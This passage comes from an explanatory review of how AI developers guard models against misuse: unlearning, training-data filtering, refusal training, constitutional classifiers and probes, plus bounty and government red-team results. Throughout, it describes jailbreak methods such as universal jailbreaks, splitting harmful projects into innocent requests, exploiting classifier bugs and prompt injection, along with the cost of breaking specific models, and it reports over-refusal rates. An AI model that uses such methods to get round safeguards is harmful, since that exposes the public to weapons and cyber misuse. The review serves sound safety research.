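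Publishing dangerous questions would have defeated the purpose, so the writers asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind or lies close to it. For example, they included general laboratory techniques for reconstructing viruses but left out anything like instructions for making smallpox. They also withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish, and tested two models on them privately. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is fair evidence that, at least in biology, scores on the public questions reflect a model's more hazardous knowledge.

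A model that guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions scores about 25%, so the goal of unlearning is to lower the score on questions about hazardous knowledge to roughly that level without lowering scores on anything else.

The unlearning method that Li and colleagues proposed became a standard point of comparison under the name RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, the *activations*, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU retrains a few layers to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

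L = L_forget + α·L_retain

The first term uses hazardous texts, such as the scientific papers behind the biology questions:

L_forget = average of ‖h_new(x) − c·u‖²

Here h_new(x) stands for the activations that text x produces at one chosen layer of the model under treatment. The vector u is a random direction, and the number c sets how far to push along it. The term is small when hazardous text produces activations close to c·u, whatever the text was about. The second term uses ordinary text from Wikipedia:

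L_retain = average of ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖²

In this term, h_old(x) stands for the activations that the same text produced in the original model. The term is small when the treated model handles ordinary text as it did before. The number α sets the balance between the terms. If α is too small, the model loses general ability, and if it is too large, the hazardous knowledge stays.

The random direction must stay the same throughout training. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond forgetting* that if researchers draw a new one at every step, the activations end up roughly where they started. They also say the push floods the model with noise that obscures its access to the knowledge. If so, RMU hides the knowledge and may not delete it.

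Li and colleagues also described a version called CUT, which uses a less arbitrary direction. It compares the model's activations under two prompts, one telling the model that it is an expert in a subject such as penetration testing and the other that it is a novice, and pushes towards the novice activations. On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, CUT lowered the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. On the larger Yi-34B, biology fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and MMLU from 72.9% to 69.0%. Three older unlearning methods either left much more of the hazardous knowledge in place or did much more damage to the model's other abilities.

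A score near 25%, the level expected from random guessing, may mean that a model can no longer make sense of the text, not just that it lacks the hazardous facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing the longest answer to each WMDP biology question gives 46%. A capable model that lacked only the facts might pick up on cues like that and score well above 25%. Unlearned models also often produce gibberish, which fits this explanation.

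### Erased or only hidden

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in the unlearned model. They trained a simple program to read answers from the model's activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated attack on Yi-34B, but with only two questions, one from biology and one from cybersecurity. The attack extracted the answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours. They acknowledged that their method did not stop people from teaching the knowledge back to an open-weight model.

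A model that quickly relearns something after unlearning may have kept the knowledge, or it may just learn quickly. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested which explanation was right by using sets of facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. After unlearning all the facts in a set, they retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the held-out fifth. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so if accuracy on the held-out facts recovers, they must still have been in the model. As a check, they ran the same test with invented birthdays that a model had never seen, and it got no more than 31.2% of the held-out ones right.

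Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary questions by no more than 5%. For knowledge acquired in the original training, retraining restored at least 88% of the accuracy, so most of that knowledge had remained in the model. The 88% is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the original model's, after both received the same retraining. If the original model scored 60% on the held-back questions, for example, the unlearned one would score about 53% or better. Guessing accounts for 25 points of both scores, so the unlearned model would have recovered about 80% of the original's lead over guessing.

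Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 25%, retraining still brought back high accuracy on the supposedly forgotten facts. A method built specifically to resist retraining also failed. The results were encouraging only for the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught to a model before unlearning them. In that test, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. They suspect that late additions to a model are superficial and easy to reverse. If so, researchers who plant facts in a model and then remove them are testing unlearning on an easier problem than the one that matters for misuse.

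Later work found much the same. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Tang and Khanna (2026) found in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* that 32 steps of retraining closed over half of the gap created by SimNPO, a more recent method.

How much this matters depends on who has the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, and at these prices unlearning is barely an obstacle. A user of a hosted model can retrain it only if the developer sells that as a service, as some do. Against everyone else, hiding the knowledge may work nearly as well as erasing it, provided that no clever wording brings it out. But Deeb and Roger note that other researchers had already extracted hazardous information from RMU models with handwritten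 jailbreaks after automated ones had mostly failed. They concede that safety may not require erasure, but they argue for demanding it anyway because nobody can try every jailbreak, and claims of resistance therefore tend to be too optimistic.

### Attempts at lasting unlearning, and what they damage

Tang and Khanna proposed an addition to existing unlearning methods that pulls the activations for unwanted texts together and pushes them away from those for ordinary texts. This lets a method remove the first group while disturbing the second less. They combined it with five methods across several models and benchmarks, and it improved the overall score in all 25 combinations. It also made the forgotten knowledge harder to recover. Part of this evidence comes from a benchmark about fictitious authors, whose details a model learns late in training, and Deeb and Roger's results with birthdays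 suggest that knowledge learned late is easier to remove.

Another approach is to unlearn first and then *distil*, training a fresh model to imitate the first. The fresh model learns only from the first model's outputs, so knowledge that the first model retains but no longer displays should not carry over. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 proof of concept by Lee and colleagues that used distillation similarly and achieved lasting suppression, but only in models of up to 500 million parameters and against at most 500 steps of retraining to recover the knowledge. Distillation also loses some of unlearning's main advantage because it requires training another model.

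Even if unlearning lasted, it would have to be precise. Li and colleagues found that their unlearned model kept its scores in college biology and college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which a medical student or a junior network administrator would ask about. Their method worked best when the ordinary text was very different from the hazardous text, so it had little information for separating general virology from knowledge of weapons.

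The damage can also extend to questions unrelated to the removed subject. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked unlearned models which pigment makes plants green. An RMU model answered correctly, but it produced nonsense when the same question followed a preface mentioning terms such as "biosecurity". To measure this effect, they changed the text around MMLU questions to bring it closer to the forgotten subject while keeping the right answers the same. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. RMU-LAT is a variant of RMU with extra training against attacks, and RA² is their own method.

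| Method | Question alone | Hazard-related words added | After a WMDP question | After a harmful-sounding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.4 | 51.5 | 29.4 | 50.0 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.5 | 24.6 | 42.2 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 55.7 | 43.0 | 56.2 |

After a WMDP question, the RMU model did little better than guessing on ordinary exam questions. An unmodified model might also lose a few points after a distracting question, so the differences between methods are more informative than the drops. RMU probably does badly because it pushes activations in a random direction, into a region that ordinary text never reaches and the later layers can't use. RA² instead moves the activations for hazardous text towards the nearest ones that ordinary text produces. Ling and colleagues designed both RA² and some of the tests, so a good result for RA² is not surprising, but the weakness they found in RMU is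 real and a standard exam would miss it.

The choice of direction can also affect a model's other behaviour. Dang and colleagues replaced the random direction with one they associated with truthfulness. The hazardous-knowledge score of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell from 55.7% to 25.0%. Its average score on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness rose by 6.6 points, but its MMLU score dropped from 59.6% to 53.0%. They also shifted how models judged the sentiment of a text. These effects might be useful, but they also mean that a developer who removes some virology knowledge could unintentionally change how the model behaves elsewhere.

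### Leaving the documents out

Deeb and Roger dismissed filtering as impractical because the training sets are so large. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, showed that the screening itself can take little compute. They screened the data in two stages.

The first stage of the filter searched every document for listed terms, such as "pathogen". Another language model had compiled the list from 24,453 biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected for unlearning. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated the probability that each remaining document contained hazardous content. The researchers had trained it on some 198,000 documents, including papers that experts had labelled as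 hazardous or as ordinary biology. They left out documents that scored above a set threshold.

The full run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. That share should shrink for bigger models, because training on a document takes more computation as the model grows, while screening it takes the same amount.

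O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering. They preferred removing too much to removing too little, so for most of the training they skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, 8.42% of the total. For some filtered models, they used the classifier in a short final phase, which nearly halved the number of documents removed in that phase.

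O'Brien and colleagues also used stricter versions of the WMDP biology questions so that the models could not exploit clues such as answer length. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On multiple-choice questions, they showed clearly less hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered model, but slightly more than models treated with *circuit breaking*, a method related to RMU that scrambles the activations produced by harmful text.

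The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading. That is some evidence against the early premise that a capable system helps whoever uses it. But the test of harmless biology covered only high-school and college material. O'Brien and colleagues left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the filtered models are less useful to the people most likely to notice a loss, such as virologists.

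Filtering differs most from unlearning in its *tamper resistance*, meaning how much further training a safeguard survives when someone tries to undo it. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text, more than ten times as long as the best alternatives in the study. They also resisted retraining on harmless Wikipedia text, which quickly made circuit breaking fail. This makes sense if unlearning leaves the knowledge in the model and only weakly suppresses it, because retraining then only has to undo the suppression, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject.

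In absolute terms the barrier is still low. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to do that could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be a bigger obstacle. They used papers that Li and colleagues had already collected, and suggest that gathering such a collection could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. A state could do this easily, but a novice would probably fail, and a person able to pick out the right papers already has some of the expertise that the model was supposed to supply.

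O'Brien and colleagues also tried to misinform models, rather than just leave them ignorant, by training them on false biology. The false documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and sometimes raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with the vocabulary.

These results may not extend far. The study covered one hazardous subject, and its models were small, less capable than other open models of their size, and not trained to hold a conversation. A filter also has to work in every language on the web and catch hazardous passages in documents that use none of the listed terms. Because filtering works only during training, the developer can't simply fix the finished model if the filter misses hazardous passages or discards something valuable.

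### When the user brings the text

Filtering removes facts from a model but not its ability to use information in a passage it is given. O'Brien and colleagues had a commercial language model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and tested their own models on these with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model that can find an answer in a passage about medieval farming can also find one in a passage about viruses, because the skill is the same. Any model with a search tool could in principle fetch such passages.

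One reply, which O'Brien and colleagues make themselves, is that a person who can find the text could read it without help. This is reasonable when the answer is in a single abstract. It is weaker when the useful information is scattered across fifty technical papers, because a model could combine and explain material that a novice would never get through.

The two safeguards complement each other because filtering withstands retraining, while circuit breaking makes it harder for models to use a supplied passage. Combining them also worked better against several other attacks than using either alone. However, no model withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text. This is a serious gap for open-weight models, since an attacker can do both.

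The same ability could be an advantage on a hosted model. A developer could train one filtered model for everyone and give approved researchers access to a separate library of sensitive documents. With those documents, the researchers would get the help they need even though the model itself contains little knowledge of the subject.

Filtering also does nothing to prevent misuse that doesn't depend on rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which researchers removed toxic text from the training data and found that this sometimes made models easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. They suggest that knowledge and inclination work differently. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, and a model that never sees them can't guess them, but it needs no such facts to produce insults or go along with harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues likewise report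 that filtering seems better at preventing help with weapons than at preventing offensive text. Filtering presumably wouldn't prevent personalised scam emails either, since they need little beyond fluent writing and some persuasion.

### What developers say they do

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have said publicly that they filter harmful content out of their training data. Anthropic's statement is in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a document describing the models and their safety tests. According to O'Brien and colleagues, who cite all three statements, none of the developers explained precisely what they had removed, how they had found it, how much there was or how they had checked the result.

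It is hard to judge what filtering has achieved in practice, because an outsider who finds that a commercial model knows little about a dangerous technique can't tell whether this is due to filtering, refusal training or chance. The public evidence that filtering works therefore comes from small research models. The evidence on unlearning also comes from small models. Li and colleagues, and later Deeb and Roger, ran their experiments on open-weight models with between 7 and 34 billion parameters, not on the hosted products that most people use. There is no direct evidence that either safeguard has prevented any harm.

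Bengio and colleagues note that limiting what a model can do may conflict with a company's business goals. A developer that keeps its weights private may also see little need to filter if it trusts its other safeguards. The case for filtering is stronger for open-weight models, because it is one of the few measures that a developer can take before release and that users can't quickly undo.

### Facts can go, but skills have to stay

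Biology is the favourable case for removal because the most dangerous knowledge about pathogens consists largely of specific facts and procedures that few people outside a small profession need. A company could sell a chatbot trained without any text on enhancing viruses, and most customers would not notice.

For chemistry, Li and colleagues published questions to measure a model's hazardous knowledge but did not try to remove that knowledge, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

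Computer security is harder still. More than 1,000 of the 4,157 questions in one version of WMDP require the model to interpret program code or network data. Attackers need this skill, but so do the engineers who repair the systems. Li and colleagues expected that unlearning such knowledge might hurt defenders as much as attackers. It also isn't clear what a developer would delete. Deeb and Roger could not use their test on programming because it requires separate facts that give no clue to one another, and programming skill doesn't consist of such facts.

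The leading models make this problem worse. OpenAI's Astra found two unreported browser flaws through a general ability to analyse software, and it can't have been repeating a document about them from its training data. Filtering out every published account of an attack might slow such a model down, but it could still analyse how programs work and therefore how they fail. A developer could prevent that only by making the model a poor programmer, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for. Something similar may happen in biology as models get better at reasoning and can infer more of what a filter left out.

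Li and colleagues suggested offering two versions of a model when attackers and defenders need the same abilities. The public would get a version with the hazardous knowledge removed, and approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, would get the original. This works for facts, but the public version would still need most of the programming skill that makes the original dangerous. The developer therefore has to find a way to stop that version from using the skill for harmful requests.

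## Refusing harmful requests and blocking harmful answers

*Refusal training*, the older way to stop a model from using a dangerous skill for harm, teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Several developers now also protect their hosted models with *classifiers*, which screen requests and answers.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model that has only learned to continue text will respond to a request for help making nerve gas about as readily as to a harmless request. Developers begin to change this by training the model on example responses. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, describes the usual kind of example, which pairs a harmful request with a safe refusal. Other examples pair ordinary requests with useful answers. Training on both adjusts the model's parameters to make such responses more probable.

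Preference training follows, most commonly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Typically, a rater sees two answers to the same request, A and B, and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a scoring model, which gives each answer a number r, so that the formula

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

fits the choices as closely as possible. Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer with a lead of two points should win about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If raters prefer a refusal when the request is for nerve gas and a recipe when it is for soup, training rewards both habits. Without the soup comparisons, the chatbot could score well by refusing everything.

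This training makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests but does not guarantee that it will. The model learned from a limited sample of requests, and nobody can predict which new requests it will treat as similar to the harmful ones. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, and it is *universal* if it works across most harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues point out that the ratings can be inconsistent or mistaken, and that developers struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for every situation. Labunets found that refusals in one small open-weight model depended on a narrow part of the model's internal activity, which made them brittle.

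Developers also use adversarial training, in which they collect or invent jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. This helps against known jailbreaks and close variants, but attackers keep finding new ones.

Two newer methods train models to handle doubtful requests differently. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about that policy before answering. The model can then apply the policy's reasoning to an unfamiliar request, where an older model would rely on the request's similarity to its training examples. With GPT-5, OpenAI also introduced "safe completion", which rewards the most useful answer that stays within the policy. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous together can get a list of combinations to avoid but no help with producing toxic gas. This suits requests that could come from either a worried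 parent or a poisoner, because the model doesn't have to determine which one is asking. It still has to judge where useful detail becomes dangerous, which it also learns from training.

Refusal training seems to have improved. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need two or three attempts on average against Sol and about twelve against Astra. That difference matters, but an attacker can still make twelve attempts in an afternoon unless the developer closes the account first.

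### Classifiers built from written rules

A classifier can catch a request that the model should have refused. The best-documented design is in *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). It starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but not help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or producing them on a larger scale.

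A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of requests and answers in each category. Software translates and rephrases these, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the subject in many forms. The researchers add harmless requests to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

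Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's request before the model answers. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, without waiting for a check at the end.

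To teach the second classifier to judge unfinished answers, the researchers add up its errors over every possible stopping point:

L = λ·L_next + Σ error(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. The sum penalises a classifier that detects harm only in the last sentence. L_next measures how well the model still predicts the next token, and including it with weight λ helps keep training stable.

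### Thousands of hours of attempts

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to break it, of whom about 183 were active over two months. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of their questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak worked on a question if the answer contained at least half as much of the expected detail as an unguarded model's answers. From usage logs, they estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

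None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions by that standard, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. The best participant reached six by combining several reports. One apparent success exploited a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. A real attacker would use such an error too, so testing the classifier alone is not enough.

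The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper and less restrictive version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. They discarded attacks that failed even on a model with no refusal training. Of the rest, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone, and fewer than 5% succeeded when the classifiers were added. The test included kinds of attack that were not in the classifiers' training data. Making the classifiers larger and training them on more examples also blocked more attacks, so in this case better engineering made misuse harder without any change in law.

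Automated attacks can't adapt as people do, and human attackers got past the safeguards in a public trial soon afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same work, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in February 2025 trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

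The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether their answers were good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the chemistry to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although it could have repaired them on a live service. But some real attackers would have more to gain than the participants, who were competing for prizes of $10,000 and $20,000.

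Simon Willison, a software developer, objected to the emphasis on universal jailbreaks because a jailbreak that works on only some questions also exposes a gap. Sharma and colleagues defend the emphasis by arguing that a novice can't check the answers and needs reliable, detailed help with most steps of a long process. In their simplified model, each step has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, so ten steps would all succeed only about 0.6% of the time.

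That calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't find the missing steps elsewhere. A jailbreak that works on one question will often work on similar ones, and a person with some training may need help with only one or two steps. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for semi-skilled attackers, who might get a lot of help from a partial jailbreak.

### Cheaper classifiers that read the whole exchange

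The first classifier that checked answers did not see the requests, so it could miss answers that looked harmless on their own but were harmful in context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but took 50% more compute to run.

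Cunningham and colleagues reduce the computation needed by screening in two stages. In the final version, the first stage is a *probe*, a very small program that multiplies the activations the guarded model has already computed by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. During training, they average the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. For one open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, they calculate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

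If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two scores. The system did this for about 5.5% of traffic. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk jailbreak got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and a universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
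|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| First two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers attacked the final version for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues call this version the most robust system they tested, but there were too few jailbreaks to support that ranking. At the first two-stage version's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to produce about 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks, so finding only one could easily be luck. There is better evidence that the newer designs beat the old pair. Together, the newer designs had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, although the questions and rewards changed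 between some of the tests.

A zero in the table also means only that the paid participants failed. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the first two-stage version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The saving in computation is much clearer. Sharma and colleagues estimated that their classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. If the older pair in the table added about the same amount, the final version would add less than 1%, and a company under pressure to cut costs would have little reason to switch it off.

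### What the UK's testers found

Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of several companies by attacking them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI says its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

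The time needed to break the safeguards had grown, though. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop one.

The seven-hour figure is for one of the best-defended systems on one of the best-defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) contrasted five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that a few harmful requests got an answer without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Capability accounted for only about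 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, and AISI thinks a company's effort on defences matters much more.

Later results suggest that experts can still bypass safeguards, at least on computer security. The Decoder reported in 2026 that AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version was any better.

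AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for the model's successor, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before its release, according to OpenAI documentation described in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a post on the site of the security company Penligent. Some took only hours to develop, and OpenAI reported that it had countered the specific attacks. AISI has also automated part of this work with a technique, announced in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In its published updates up to late October 2026, AISI has not reported any system that withstood its testing.

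Two systems held out in a test with a less determined attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with an automated toolkit. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, and finding one for Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all subjects or $24 for cyber alone.

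FAR.AI calls its figures optimistic because they assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. GPT-5.6 Sol's good result is compatible with AISI's success against the same model before its release, because AISI's testers were experts who could adapt their attacks, and OpenAI had repaired some weaknesses in the meantime.

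Bengio and colleagues reported in their November 2025 update that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. The figure concerns *prompt injection*, which usually means that an outsider hides instructions in something a model reads for its user, such as a web page, and the user is the victim. Bengio and colleagues define the term more broadly, as inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, but their figure comes from developers' own reports of prompt-injection tests on models released between April 2024 and July 2025. It does not measure a would-be poisoner's chance of getting a weapon recipe or the success of universal jailbreaks. If the attempts were independent, a 50% chance within ten attempts would mean about 7% for each attempt, so the same result can sound alarming or reassuring depending on which number is reported.

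### Who gets turned away by mistake

Lowering any classifier's threshold blocks more attacks but also stops more legitimate users, which is called *over-refusal*. The prototype that refused 44% of traffic was an extreme case. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the later chemical-weapons version had a refusal rate 0.38 percentage points higher than the same model without classifiers, which was not a statistically significant difference.

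Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38% and describe a large improvement. But in their table, the older pair of classifiers already refused 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Most of the apparent reduction in over-refusal therefore came before the new design, perhaps from better training examples and thresholds. They measured the 0.05% over a month of real traffic in a "shadow deployment", in which the classifiers judged conversations without affecting what users saw.

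A rate of 0.05% is one exchange in 2,000, or 5,000 refusals a day on a service with ten million daily exchanges. Nobody knows how many of those refusals would involve real attempts at harm, but most would presumably be mistakes, because people who want to build chemical weapons are very rare.

The mistakes also mainly affect people in certain fields. Sharma and colleagues found that over-refusal increased more for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than a separate classifier did. A toxicologist may run into the safeguard far more often than a novelist. An average over all traffic doesn't show this, so it would help if developers also published refusal rates for working chemists, biologists and security engineers. One remedy is to refuse vetted professionals less often.

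### A harmful project made of innocent requests

Better training and larger classifiers can reduce many of these errors, but a more basic problem would remain even if a classifier judged every exchange correctly. Suppose a harmful project requires ten pieces of information, each with an ordinary use in medicine, industry or teaching. If the safeguard allows all ten, an attacker can collect them separately and combine them. If it blocks any of them, it turns away people with good reasons to ask.

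In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov and colleagues made a general version of this argument. They concluded that filtering a model's answers by their meaning has limits that better machine learning can't remove, and that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security. Sharma and colleagues report that participants in Anthropic's first test tried many approaches, including dividing harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts, but none produced a universal jailbreak.

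The same difficulty can arise with a single request, as when a nurse and a poisoner ask about the same lethal dose. This is probably one reason biology has stronger safeguards than computer security, where defenders and attackers often need the same help. AISI suggests that subjects with fewer harmless uses are easier to safeguard without hurting legitimate work.

The argument from divided tasks shows that no filter can be perfect, but not how many attackers could exploit the gap. To divide a project, a person must know roughly what the steps are and how to combine the answers, which is much of what a novice would want from the model. A weaker model without safeguards might help with the planning, but its mistakes would carry over into the plan. Some projects also contain steps with hardly any innocent use, and a classifier can disrupt a project by blocking just one essential step.

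A developer's safeguards can also use context from several conversations. OpenAI says it has made Astra's safeguards better at this, which should make it harder to spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking chats. It doesn't help if the attacker divides the work among several companies' models, since no single company then sees the whole project.

More generally, layering safeguards makes attacks harder. If refusal training, a request classifier and an answer classifier each stopped 90% of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in a thousand would get through. But an attack that gets past one layer is more likely to get past another, especially if both were trained on the same examples. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, their probe agreed less closely with a separate classifier than two such classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the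 probe with a classifier therefore worked better than combining two classifiers, even though the probe and the classifier were trained on similar data.

A successful attack can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science test under two attacks. It scored 49% under one and 32.3% under the other, compared with 74.2% normally. A novice would have trouble telling which answers were wrong. The drop in accuracy varies by attack, however, and AISI's universal jailbreaks left most of the accuracy intact.

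### Novices, gangs and states

Refusals and classifiers protect best against novices. A novice who wants help with a biological weapon from one of the best-defended models has to get past safeguards that take experts hours to defeat, and then judge answers that the attack may have degraded. The protection weakens when somebody publishes a jailbreak, but a company that runs a hosted model can fix the flaw and ban accounts that repeatedly attempt jailbreaks, so the published one may not work for long.

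Novices can also choose a different model, so a refusal from Claude may achieve little if Grok is capable enough for the job and costs $58 to break. FAR.AI found that some attacks that worked on the weaker models used building blocks anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. All the weaknesses it found belonged to known classes of attack that other companies already defended against, so the research needed to fix them exists, and the remaining question is whether a company will spend the money to use it. Models with published weights are weaker still, since users can remove the refusals.

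A skilled criminal group could afford to get past most of these barriers. Six or seven hours of an expert's time is a small expense for a gang that expects a large ransom, and even $14,000 might be a small expense. Such groups mostly work in computer crime, where legitimate and harmful requests are also hardest to tell apart. The safeguards can still reduce a gang's profits if the company fixes flaws quickly, because the gang then has to pay again for each new jailbreak. The safeguards probably deter small frauds more than large ones, but none of these tests measured whether the number of victims fell.

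There is even less evidence about states, because none of the attackers in these tests had a government's time, money or intelligence services. But small teams of experts have broken the strongest systems in hours or days, so a capable state probably could too.

Safeguards that only delay misuse can still be useful. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when it becomes cheap and widely available. Software companies could use that period to fix flaws, and health authorities to prepare for an outbreak. Its length depends on how quickly less protected models catch up. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones.

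## Checking who the customer is

A classifier that reads only the conversation can't tell a nurse from a poisoner if both ask the same question. *Customer verification* means checking who a user is, and sometimes for what purpose they want access, before granting it. This lets a developer offer *tiered access*, in which vetted users get abilities that the developer withholds from the public. A job at a hospital is harder to fake than a message that begins "I'm a nurse", though it doesn't prove good intent.

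### From an identity card to an access tier

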